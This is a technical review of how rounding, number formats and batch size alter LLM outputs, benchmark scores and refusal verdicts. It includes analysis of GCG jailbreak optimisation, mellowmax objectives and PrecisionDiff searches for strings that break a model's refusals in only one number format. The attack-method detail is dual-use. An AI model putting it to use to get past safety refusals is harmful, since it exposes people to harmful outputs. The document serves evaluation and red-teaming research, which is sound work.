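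Treating token changes as independent can still be a good approximation. When the maths-trained Qwen model answered 256 questions both one at a time and in batches of 32, the top token changed at 197 positions and 53.8% of the answers differed. If 197 changes were scattered at random over 256 answers, about 54% of the answers would contain at least one. This result comes from one small model and one kind of question, and attack prompts may produce a different mix of margins.

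### One prompt, a thousand answers

Thinking Machines measured the effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to where the model gives Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This variation disappeared when the team switched to batch-invariant kernels.

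The first split accounts for little of the variety. Only eight answers diverged from the rest there, so they account for at most eight of the 80 different texts. The other 72 or more began with "Queens, New York" and diverged later, as we would expect if each answer passes through many near-ties. An evaluation that compared only the opening sentence would have found almost perfect agreement.

The split also barely changed the meaning, since Queens is part of New York City. Thinking Machines counted distinct strings, so two responses that differed by one comma would count as different. The experiment shows how easily the text changes in ordinary serving, but it used only one harmless prompt and did not measure how often the substance of an answer changes.

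### What happens to benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues measured whether such differences affect scores. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek made these by training versions of Qwen and Llama on output from its R1 model. The chat models could write up to 2,048 tokens and the reasoning models up to 32,768.

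The tasks were 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 500 problems from the MATH500 set, and programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The team ran every model on every task in 12 configurations, covering all combinations of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They used greedy decoding throughout and ran all 12 configurations in each of BF16, FP16 and FP32.

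The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME. The accuracy figure is the standard deviation of the overall score, in percentage points. The length figure is the standard deviation in tokens for each problem, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
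| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the first row as a variation of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the gaps between the highest and lowest results were larger. The best and worst of 12 scores must differ by at least 17 points to give a standard deviation of 9.15 points.

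That is a large difference for a model whose weights and prompts haven't changed, but AIME's small size exaggerates it. With 30 problems, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, where one answer is worth 0.2 points, the standard deviation for all four models was between 0.8 and 1.6 points in BF16 and at most 0.23 in FP32. FP16 usually fell between the two, although its standard deviation was slightly higher than BF16's for one reasoning model on each of the two maths sets.

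The grid varies GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The paper's appendix also gives the spread for each combination of GPU type and number of GPUs, so only batch size varies. For the reasoning version of Qwen on AIME, the standard deviation in BF16 ranged from 3.3 to 13.5 points across the four hardware setups. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, it ranged from 0.2 to 1.7. Batch size alone can therefore move a score by about as much as the full grid does, though each of these figures comes from only three runs.

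The chat models are the better guide to most attack evaluations because responses in those evaluations are hundreds of tokens long rather than tens of thousands. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave at least two different responses to 77.6% of the MATH500 problems in BF16, 36% in FP16 and 9.2% in FP32. When its responses diverged, they did so after an average of 38 tokens in BF16 and 285 in FP16. A 150-token response in FP16 would therefore often end before the first difference appeared.

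FP32 reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them. For the reasoning version of Qwen on MATH500, 2.2% of problems still diverged in FP32 according to the paper's main text, or 5.8% according to its appendix. Both are far below the 99.6% that diverged in BF16.

Rounding also affects responses when tokens are drawn at random, because it changes the probabilities from which the software draws. Yuan and colleagues averaged four sampled runs of MATH500 in each of six configurations, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.3–0.6 points in BF16. It is hard to tell how much of this came from rounding, because random sampling also contributes. On AIME, even with 64 runs per configuration, the reasoning version of Qwen varied more in FP32 than in BF16.

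Commercial services show a similar instability, though the cause is less certain. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5–15% between the best and worst runs. Longer outputs tended to be less stable, which fits the idea that each extra token is another chance to diverge.

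Their paper also mentions a gap of up to 70% between two hypothetical scores, not between two actual runs. The higher score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs answered it correctly, and the lower score only if all ten did. For Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, these scores were 75% and 3% on college mathematics.

Atil and colleagues used all five models through hosted services, so they couldn't see the batch size, number format or hardware. They suspected that the variation in answers came from the techniques services use to process many requests efficiently. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without those techniques, its answers were repeatable. This fits the batch-size explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the local run also differed from the service in other ways.

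### A different text can get the same verdict

An attack success rate counts verdicts, and many different texts can receive the same verdict. Yuan and colleagues note that, on their own benchmarks, replacing "the" with "that" does not necessarily make a correct answer wrong. In one of the question sets that Atil and colleagues used, GPT-4o's text varied across ten runs of every question, but the model chose the same option all ten times on 95.2% of the questions.

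The task affects how often a different response gets a different verdict. Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 runs of a Qwen chat model with 3 billion parameters on 164 programming problems. The two runs produced identical programs, token for token, for only 26.2% of the problems, but all but four problems (97.6%) had the same pass-or-fail test result in both runs.

The same model did much worse on 100 school maths problems, where the verdict changed on 19. Nine answers were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Only 2% of the verdicts changed for a Llama model of the same size, which answered 66% of the problems correctly. But the Llama model also had its proper chat template, so the comparison doesn't establish that more accurate models are more stable.

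In an attack evaluation, a flip is a change in the verdict on the same prompt, such as from refusal to compliance, when only the running conditions change. Changing a token in the middle of a firm refusal will probably leave it a refusal. A changed token at the start may matter more if the model was nearly as likely to open with "Sure" as with "I cannot". A changed token is also much more likely to alter the verdict of an exact-string test than that of a judge that looks for harmful content.

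The maths result also applies to attack success rates, because they are averages too. If ten prompts out of 100 flip from refusal to compliance and nine flip the other way, the success rate rises by only one percentage point. Two laboratories could therefore report almost the same success rate for an attack but disagree about whether it worked on 19 of the prompts.

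## How often batch size changes a refusal

Most attack evaluations depend on whether a model refuses, and batch size may affect refusals more or less than it affects answers to maths problems. The most direct published measurement is probably in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It combines four experiments by one independent researcher, whose Banterhearts project also published longer technical reports on them. For a typical small model, batching changed fewer than 1% of labels, and a manual check suggested that most of those changes were scoring errors.

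### Three small models on a laptop

Kadadekar first tested three chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3.2 series and one from Qwen, on a laptop GPU. The models ran on vLLM in FP16, with greedy decoding and at most 256 tokens per answer. Kadadekar ran each prompt alone and then in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A scoring program labelled every answer, and a batched answer counted as a flip if its label differed from the label for the same prompt run alone.

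One group of prompts tested what Kadadekar calls safety. It included plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and harmful requests in hand-written disguises such as role play. Other prompts in the group tested for social bias (BBQ) or belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The control group was multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science (MMLU and ARC). If batching changed labels equally often in both groups, the cause would be general instability rather than anything particular to safety training.

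Kadadekar found that batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the control labels. The full study, which included several side experiments, had 31,410 scored rows. Kadadekar also submitted some prompts to vLLM as a single list to ensure they shared a batch. This changed 0.80% of safety labels, and in 99.4% of cases the two methods agreed on whether a prompt's label changed.

*Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) found that the models complied with 36.5% of the harmful prompts when these were processed one at a time and 36.8% when they were processed in batches, so batching would hardly have changed an attack success rate. Compressing the weights had a far larger effect in a side experiment on 55 harmful prompts, where the Qwen model's average safety score fell from 0.80 with 8-bit weights to 0.20 with 2-bit weights. None of the experiments compared FP16 with BF16.

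A follow-up on 187 prompts found flips about three times as often, at 1.68% for safety prompts and 0.42% for the control. It adds little independent evidence, because Kadadekar chose the prompts partly for having flipped before, and a flip recurs whenever the computation repeats exactly.

### Flips that came from the scoring program

The scoring program detected refusals by matching phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. One refusal of an AdvBench request used a curly apostrophe in this phrase, so the program counted it as compliance. That prompt produced five of the 49 safety flips in the original analysis because it appeared in several batch sizes. Of the 44 flips that remained after the fix, only 12 were on harmful requests, and the other 32 were changes in bias or truthfulness scores.

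The fix also weakens the evidence that batching makes models less safe. *Technical Report 138 v2* reports that 13 of 17 flips on harmful requests went from refusal to compliance, a statistically significant result (p = 0.049). But this count includes the five apostrophe errors. Without them, 8 of 12 flips went from refusal to compliance, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time.

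Manual review removed more of the flips. One reviewer read 63 candidate flips and judged 17 (27%) to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the rest were the same refusal in different words. Kadadekar infers a true rate of roughly 0.16%, about one comparison in 600. That figure appears to be 27% of the uncorrected rate of 0.6%. Using the corrected rate of 0.51% would give 0.14%.

This estimate could be too high or too low. No second person checked the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer also read only candidates whose labels had changed, so the estimate leaves out any real flip that the phrase rules missed, such as a refusal that became "I can't recommend this, but here is how". A small Qwen model acting as judge was not much help as a check, because on a sample from the follow-up it agreed with the program on about 67% of answers, only slightly better than chance given how common each label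 was.

### Fifteen models on a larger GPU

In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026), Kadadekar then ran the same kind of test on 15 models with 0.4 to 3.8 billion parameters, this time on a workstation-class Nvidia GPU. Batching changed 0.75% of safety labels and 0.80% of control labels, so the excess of safety flips disappeared.

The report also gives average flip rates by task for the first seven models:

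| Prompts | What the label records | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (AdvBench) | Refusal | 0.3% |
| Disguised harmful requests | Refusal | 0.8% |
| Bias questions (BBQ) | Bias | 0.2% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Truthfulness | 2.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Correct answer | 0.5% |
| Science (ARC) | Correct answer | 0.5% |

The average flip rate across the two refusal rows, weighted by the number of prompts, is about 0.6%. Nobody checked these flips by hand. If scoring errors were as common here as on the laptop, the real rate would be well below 0.6%.

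Safety looked more fragile than capability in these seven models, with safety labels flipping at a rate of 0.63% and control labels at 0.47%. This seems to be because TruthfulQA was counted as a safety test, since leaving it out lowers the safety rate to about 0.4%. Kadadekar's own appendix lists TruthfulQA as a capability task.

Safety flip rates varied much more between models than between task groups. Microsoft's phi-2 had the highest rate, 2.39%, and TinyLlama had no flips. Across the 15 models, the share of answers whose text changed at all had a correlation of 0.909 with the safety flip rate, while the method of safety training did not predict it. Batching changed the text of 42.9% of phi-2's answers and 6.4% of TinyLlama's. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a fixed scoring program can't change its label unless the text changes.

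Once a batch held more than one prompt, its size had little effect on how often answers changed. In the first seven models, about 12% of answers changed when the prompt shared a batch, whether with one other prompt or with 31. This would make sense if the main difference is between the kernels used for a single sequence and those used for several. But every comparison used the prompt alone as its baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how often answers would differ between batches of 16 and 32.

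#### Which way the labels moved

On the laptop, more answers flipped to compliance than to refusal. The 15-model test showed the opposite, with 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. These category names are misleading, because the task rates imply that fewer than half of the flips in the first seven models came from harmful requests. Many of the others must be bias or truthfulness answers that got better or worse. Across all 35,100 safety comparisons, the net change was 78 labels, or 0.2 percentage points.

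Llama-3.2-1B's answers flipped in opposite directions in the two tests. On the laptop GPU, all 10 flips were towards less safe answers, though up to five of these may be the apostrophe errors. On the workstation GPU, all 11 were towards safer answers. The prompts and software also differed somewhat between the tests, so the cause is unclear, but the direction is evidently not a fixed property of the model.

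Small samples also make the direction of the flips look more certain than it is, because a prompt that flips at every batch size counts five times. Ten flips could therefore come from two prompts. The reported significance test for 159 flips in one direction against 81 in the other (p = 0.000001) treats every flip as independent.

#### Larger models

Evidence on larger models is thin. Banterhearts tested three more, with these safety flip rates:

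- Qwen2.5-7B: 0.47%
- Qwen2.5-14B: 0.30%
- Mistral-7B: 0.26%

This result and the flip rates for the smaller Qwen2.5 models (0.98% at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.68% at 3 billion) suggest that flips become rarer as models grow, but only one model was tested at each size. The raw answers were lost when a cloud session disconnected, so nobody can rescore them or look for false flips.

The three larger models changed 16–17% of their answers but flipped less than 0.5% of their safety labels. Banterhearts suggests that a model that changes more than 15% of its answers in a batch of 32 is likely to flip more than 1% of its labels. That threshold is based on a correlation in models below 4 billion parameters, so it may not be a good way to screen larger ones.

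### What else is in the batch

A shared server may process an attacker's prompt in the same batch as harmless requests or other attacks. Kadadekar, again using the laptop GPU, placed prompts in batches of eight with different kinds of other requests and found no overall effect on safety labels.

The test could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, so a null result here can't rule out a difference as small as the 2–3 points that Straznickas and colleagues lost on the leaderboard. The batching is also uncertain, because Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the intended prompts had run together.

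Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 (90%, 95% confidence interval 75–97%) were towards less safe answers. This total combines three conditions with different neighbouring prompts, each with 9 to 12 flips according to Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026). *Technical Report 143* reports a similar tendency towards less safe answers whether the neighbouring prompts were jailbreaks, harmless requests or a mixture.

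Cankaya found that the wording of neighbouring sequences doesn't affect a result, which suggests that only the size of the batch may matter. If so, the same prompts should flip in the same direction in all three conditions. The 31 flips might then represent only ten or so separate prompts, and the true confidence interval would be much wider.

### Rerunning the flips with batch-invariant kernels

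None of these experiments shows that rounding caused the flips. To test whether it did, Kadadekar took 55 rows whose labels had changed in the laptop study and reran them on an Nvidia H100, alone and in a batch. One set of runs used standard vLLM, and the other used vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, which keep a sequence's result the same in any batch.

| Kernels | Rows | Labels that changed | Texts that changed |
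|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that batch-sensitive arithmetic caused these flips. The model, prompt, GPU and scoring program were the same in both sets of runs. The texts also became identical, so a scoring error can't explain the difference. If switching kernels had made no difference, all 22 changes would occur with the standard kernels by chance about once in four million trials.

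Kadadekar picked the 55 rows because their labels had already changed, so the 22 that flipped on the H100 don't show that 40% of refusals change with batch size. Dividing 22 by the number of rows in the original study wouldn't give that rate either, because nobody reran the other rows on the H100, and some of them might flip there. Which prompts flip may depend on the machine, since 33 of the 55 selected rows did not flip on the new GPU and software.

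Only four of the 22 flips in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) were on disguised harmful requests; ten were on bias questions and eight on truthfulness. Three of those four changed from refusal to compliance on the laptop. That number may differ on the H100, where only 15 of the 22 flips went in the same direction. According to the addendum, nobody checked by hand whether the 22 label changes were real changes in behaviour. The experiment establishes the cause for three small models on one version of vLLM and one type of GPU, but only a handful of its answers are evidence about successful attacks, and none of the prompts contained an optimised attack string.

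### Why another study found 7.8%

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports a flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, 15 times Kadadekar's 0.51% and about 50 times the hand-checked estimate. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each. The rates were 4.9% for Gemma 3 12B, 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B.

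The two studies measure different things:

| | Kadadekar, laptop study | Larsen, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between runs | Batch size: 1 against 2–32 | Random seed, which greedy decoding doesn't use |
| Longest answer | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Judge | Fixed rules | Claude 3.5 Haiku, with random sampling |
| Labels for harmful requests | Refuse, comply | Refuse, partial, comply |
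| What counts as a flip | A batched answer gets a different label from the answer alone | Any of five runs gets a different label |
| Flip rate | 0.51% of comparisons | 7.8% of prompts |

Larsen kept the batch size at 32 and deliberately changed only the seed. All five answers were identical for 73.4% of prompts with the Llama model but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. Larsen attributes the variation to floating-point arithmetic in vLLM's batches, which is plausible, since the engine may not have grouped the requests in the same way each time. But Larsen did not test this with batch-invariant kernels, so these percentages don't measure the effect of batch size.

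Some of the variation came from the judge, Claude. When all five texts were identical, it still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts with Qwen 2.5, but for only 1 of 643 with Llama. At least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 therefore came from the judge. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it alone would produce about 51 of the 81 flips. For Llama, the same calculation gives only one or two flips, so most of its 5.1% flip rate probably comes from changes in the text.

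Counting any disagreement among five runs also raises the rate. If four runs refuse and one complies, the prompt counts as a flip, although only 4 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree. With a three-to-two split, 6 of the 10 disagree. At Larsen's rate of 7.8%, two given runs would disagree on roughly 3–5% of prompts, provided few prompts received all three labels. Kadadekar's rate rises if we count it Larsen's way, because each prompt had five chances to flip, one for each larger batch. Up to 2.6% of prompts may have flipped at least once.

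The "partial" label adds flips that an attack success rate would not include, because that rate counts each attack as either a success or a failure. Across all the temperatures Larsen tested, merging "partial" with "comply" reduced the flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and merging it with "refuse" reduced it to 11.4%. Larsen does not give the equivalent figures for temperature 0.

These adjustments bring the two studies' results much closer together, and the remaining gap has several possible causes. Longer answers have more chances to diverge. Larsen's prompts include 112 that mention copyrighted material, and the models' answers to these often varied between helping and refusing. Larsen does not state the number format, but if the models ran in BF16, the format their developers distribute them in, the rounding steps were eight times as large as in Kadadekar's FP16.

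For someone who plans to run each prompt once, a more useful figure from Larsen is that a single greedy run of Llama 3.1 8B got the same label as the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time. The judge also used greedy decoding. At that rate, a benchmark of 100 behaviours would have about one unrepresentative label, which could raise or lower the success rate. The greedy reruns in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* were about as stable.

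## Why optimised attacks can fail when the numerics change

Kadadekar deliberately left optimised attack strings out of the batch-size tests, and these may be less stable than ordinary prompts. A GCG search edits a string to make the model give the wanted answer, and it may stop at the first version that works. That string may then work by a margin smaller than the rounding error and fail under another number format or batch size. Researchers also tend to keep only the strings that worked, so rerunning them can turn successes into failures but not the reverse. Some of this argument follows from definitions, but the rest depends on how people run their searches, and there is little data on that.

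### One weak token is enough

In token forcing, the model has to output every token of the target $t_1,\dots,t_H$ under greedy decoding. Let $m_i$ be the target token's lead over its best rival at position $i$, with the earlier target tokens already in place:

$$m_i = \ell_{t_i} - \max_{v \neq t_i} \ell_v$$

The attack works only if every $m_i$ is positive, so large leads at some tokens don't compensate for a small lead at another. If nineteen of a target's twenty tokens lead by 6 and the other leads by 0.02, a rounding difference that reduces the smaller lead by 0.03 is enough to break the attack.

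A single unlikely token in the target can make an attack succeed much less often, even without any rounding. Llama-2 starts each response with a whitespace token that disappears when software turns the tokens into text. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on the 7-billion-parameter version with and without this token at the start of the target. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of behaviours with the token and 63% without it. When the target omitted the token, the search had to push the model away from a token it almost always outputs.

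The smallest-margin argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can be judged successful without producing the exact target. If a rounding difference changed "Sure, here is" to "Of course, here is", the attack would probably still succeed. But forcing the opening doesn't control the hundreds of tokens after it, and a near-tie at one of those positions could still lead to a refusal halfway through the answer.

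### Giving more weight to the least likely token

The standard GCG loss adds up the losses of all the target tokens, so a large gain on easy tokens can hide a weak one. Straznickas and colleagues argue that greedy decoding calls for more weight on the positions where the model is most likely to leave the target. If $c_i = -\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ is the loss of one target token, the search could simply minimise the largest $c_i$. They used a smoother version of the maximum, called mellowmax:

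$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(c_1,\dots,c_H) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega c_i}\right)$$

When $\omega$ is close to 0, this is almost the average loss. As $\omega$ grows, it approaches the largest loss.

Lowering the largest loss also protects the smallest margin. If a target token has probability $p$, no rival can have more than $1-p$, so the target token's lead is at least

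$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.9 therefore guarantees a margin of at least about 2.2. In the small Qwen model described earlier, batching in BF16 changed the top token only when the margin was 0.5 or less.

The string with the lowest loss may not be the most robust to numerical changes. Suppose an attack has a ten-token target. With string A, nine target tokens have a probability of 0.99, and the tenth has 0.45 against 0.44 for its closest rival. With string B, all ten have a probability of 0.9. String A has the lower total cross-entropy loss (about 0.89 against 1.05), but a small numerical change could put the rival ahead of its tenth token and make the attack fail under greedy decoding.

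| | String A | String B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses (standard GCG) | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Largest single loss | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Mellowmax with $\omega = 1$ | 0.123 | 0.105 |
| Smallest margin | 0.02 | at least 2.2 |

Both strings force the target. Standard GCG prefers A, which a small rounding difference could break, while mellowmax prefers B.

Straznickas and colleagues write that the new objective "dramatically increased" their optimiser's performance. This describes how well the search found working strings, not how robust those strings were. Their trojan strings still lost two or three points on the leaderboards. The team probably used mellowmax for those strings, and if so, it didn't give all of them a safe margin. It couldn't be expected to if the search stopped as soon as the model produced the target, because the weakest token might then have been only just ahead of the alternatives.

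### Where the search stops

The version of GCG that Zou and colleagues published has no such stopping rule. For a single prompt, it runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the final string, so a string that first works at step 100 may have 400 more steps to improve.

Other implementations can stop sooner. The attack toolkit PandaGuard has an option to stop once the attack is judged successful (*Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg*). A baseline attack in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which tries random tokens instead of following gradients, stops at its first success. Stopping early saves computation, and a natural way to measure an attack's efficiency is the time it takes to force the model to output a string. Straznickas and colleagues cut that time from an average of 120 seconds to 17 by tuning GCG's settings.

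Counting a behaviour as broken if the attack succeeds at any step can have the same effect as stopping the search early. Beyer and colleagues counted this way for some GCG runs, judging a response at every step. Even if the search continues past the first success, the count includes behaviours for which only one string worked, perhaps narrowly.

The distance between a first success and the boundary depends on how much one step changes the margin. Suppose replacing a token typically raises the smallest margin by about 1, and first successes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then about 5% of them would have a smallest margin below 0.05. If a step typically raised it by about 5, and first successes were spread evenly between 0 and 5, the share would be about 1%. So stopping early puts some strings near the boundary, but not necessarily most of them.

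Continuing the search would probably help, because strings that already work often have room for improvement. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the triggers that the competition's organisers had trained into the smaller model. In the final version of that model, only about 33% of these triggers had no better neighbour that GCG could find. But lowering the total loss doesn't always increase the smallest margin, as string A shows.

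### Scoring in one batch and testing in another

A GCG search usually scores the winning string alongside many other candidates, but the final test may use a different batch size. Tests of common kernels have shown that changing the batch size can alter their results, though not every change does.

Rounding can also differ between scoring and generation, even for a single string. The target is already known during the search, so the model can process all of it in one pass to compute the loss. In the final test, the model generates its answer one token at a time, so the computation has a different shape. Confirming that an attack works therefore requires generating the answer, and generating it locally only tests the batch size used.

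Picking the best of many candidates also adds a small bias. If 512 candidates had the same true loss and rounding added an independent, normally distributed error to each, the search would choose the candidate with the error that lowered its measured loss most. That loss would be about three standard deviations of the rounding error below the true loss. In practice the candidates' true losses differ, probably by far more than the rounding error, so rounding should affect the choice only among candidates with nearly equal losses.

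### Why the losses outnumber the gains

When someone reruns a set of attacks, the success rate changes by the difference between two shares:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rerun}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{local}} = P(\text{fails locally, works on rerun}) - P(\text{works locally, fails on rerun})$$

If every string in the set worked locally, none can go from failing to working when the numerics change. The success rate can then only stay the same or fall, even if rounding pushes the logits up and down evenly.

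An unselected set of prompts doesn't have this bias. In Kadadekar's tests, safety labels flipped in both directions, and the balance varied from test to test. Rerunning an attack's local failures as well as its successes can recover some of the lost success rate. The rate may still fall overall if the search stopped just past the boundary when it succeeded but far short of it when it failed.

Some numbers make the size of the effect easier to picture. The trojan track had 800 hidden triggers, so take 800 attack strings that all succeed locally. Suppose that 5% of them, or 40, have a smallest margin within the rounding noise, and that half of these fail when the batch size changes. The rerun would lose 20 strings and score

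$$\frac{800-20}{800} = 97.5\%$$

This figure is illustrative, not measured. It falls between the team's two leaderboard scores because of the numbers chosen for the example, so that is not evidence for the argument.

One could expect at most about half of the 40 strings to fail, and that assumes the top token at the weak position is as likely to change as not. In the FP16 test on the small Qwen model, only about 4% of positions with a margin below 0.05 changed their top token. At that rate, about two of the 40 strings would fail and the score would be 99.8%.

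But a forced string has many positions, and several could be fragile. In the same FP16 test, batching changed the top token at about 0.2% of all positions in ordinary Wikipedia text. If each position in a 20-token target changed independently at that rate, about 4% of targets would break. A loss of two or three percentage points could therefore occur even if optimised strings were no closer to the boundary than ordinary text, provided that only successful attacks were rerun.

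Selection has the same effect on other kinds of error. Beyer and colleagues found that a common filter in GCG software misses some strings whose tokens merge with the neighbouring text when a user types them in. Such a string may work in the search but fail as typed text, even on the same machine and with the same batch size. Judges also make errors, and a best-of-N attack, which tries many prompts until one passes, has many chances to benefit from them. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), some of the reported gains of these attacks may come from such errors. Because of these other sources of error, a failed rerun doesn't by itself show that rounding was the cause.

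### Searching for strings that work in only one format

In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts near the boundary between compliance and refusal. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, runs two copies of a model with the same weights in different number formats. It searches for a string that makes one copy comply with a harmful request while the other refuses.

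The experiment used four chat models with 7 billion parameters, 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and greedy decoding. A request counted as a success if the search found at least one string that the model refused in BF16 and answered in FP16. With up to 500 steps per request, the search succeeded on 68% to 96% of requests, depending on the model. A repeat of the test, limited to 200 steps, covered both directions and was compared with ordinary GCG running in FP16 on two of the models.

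| Model | Answered only in FP16, 500 steps | Answered only in FP16, 200 steps | Answered only in BF16, 200 steps | Ordinary GCG, answered only in FP16, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | 78% | 62% | 52% | not listed |
| Llama-2 | 68% | 68% | 72% | 8% |
| Mistral | 96% | 92% | 72% | not listed |
| Vicuna | 94% | 72% | 62% | 50% |

When Wang and colleagues loaded both copies in the same format, the outputs were identical to the last bit, so ordinary run-to-run variation doesn't explain the results. The experiment shows that, for most of these requests, at least one string succeeds in one 16-bit format and fails in the other.

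PrecisionDiff rewards a string for causing disagreement between formats and needs to find only one such string per request. Its results therefore do not show that 68% to 96% of attacks break when the format changes, and they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

The 50% rate for ordinary GCG on Vicuna is closer to normal practice, but it is also measured per request, not per string. If each of 200 steps had an independent 0.35% chance of producing a string that works only in FP16, about half of the requests would yield at least one such string. The steps are not independent, since each string differs from the last by about one token, but the calculation shows how a low rate per string can produce a high rate per request.

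The figure for Llama-2 may be only 8% because GCG passed the boundary too quickly to find many disagreements, or because it seldom broke the model within 200 steps. Undirected methods did worse. Random search, a genetic algorithm and a fuzzing tool, which makes semi-random changes to its inputs, found disagreements for at most 8% of requests on Vicuna and for none on Llama-2. Arbitrary strings evidently seldom make the two formats disagree.

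Wang and colleagues also raise an objection to the idea that optimised strings sit near the boundary. They argue that ordinary GCG moves towards the centre of the region where the jailbreak works, and that further steps seldom produce disagreements once it has crossed the boundary. They offer this as an explanation for GCG's lower rate, but they did not test it by measuring the margins of its strings directly. Their explanation is compatible with the stopping argument, because a search has to cross the boundary on its way to the centre, and a researcher who keeps the first working string keeps one found as the search crossed.

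#### What counted as a jailbreak

The judge was the phrase-matching rule from the original GCG code, applied to the first sentence of the response. The rule would count a jailbreak if the model opened agreeably and then refused, which Straznickas and colleagues saw Llama-2 do. A similar rule had agreed poorly with human labels in JailbreakBench. The search also optimises its strings to produce the kind of opening that the rule checks, which makes false positives more likely. The percentages are best read as how often the search could make the responses in the two formats open differently. The share with harmful content in only one format could be much smaller.

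*Jagged Robustness* (2026) had a similar problem with compressed models. Its attack found strings that raised harmful compliance only in compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but the responses tended to be superficially compliant rather than informative. The experiment also did not include a search for strings that break only the full model, so it can't show that compression makes a model more vulnerable overall.

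#### Which format is the more precise one

BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP16, with a machine epsilon eight times as large by Wang and colleagues' own comparison. They nevertheless treat BF16 as the "higher" precision, because most open models train in it, and describe their main result as a jailbreak that appears at lower precision. In that test, the model refuses in BF16 and complies in FP16, so the jailbreak appears in the format with finer rounding.

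The reverse search also succeeded for 52% to 72% of requests according to the paper's table, though its text gives the upper end as 90%. The paper describes the main direction as consistently easier and suggests that training in BF16 fits the model's refusals to that format. Llama-2 is an exception, with success rates of 72% in the reverse direction and 68% in the main one. A third copy of the model in FP32 would have been a better reference because it could show which 16-bit format had departed from the more exact answer.

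These results are also weak evidence about batch size. Changing the batch size alters the order of some sums within one format. Changing from FP16 to BF16 is a larger disturbance because it makes every rounding step coarser and, if the stored weights are in FP16, rounds the weights too. Strings that still work after a change of batch size might therefore fail after a change of format.

### An earlier case in image recognition

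Rounding had already undermined a stronger kind of safety claim. Some methods for image classifiers compute a radius $R$ around an image and guarantee that no change smaller than $R$ can alter the predicted label. For a simple linear classifier, which chooses between two labels by the sign of $w^{T}x + b$, the exact radius is

$$R = \frac{|w^{T}x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The numerator, like the margin between two tokens, measures how far the classifier is from changing its decision. The proof relies on exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result, so the computed radius may be slightly larger than the true one.

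*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searched for attacks within the reported radius, where a classifier's label is guaranteed not to change. The method finds the direction of the shortest path to the decision boundary, goes almost to the edge of the radius, and tries neighbouring floating-point numbers until one changes the label. It succeeded on more than 50% of random linear classifiers, up to 23% of a linear model's predictions on handwritten digits, and up to 15% of a neural network's.

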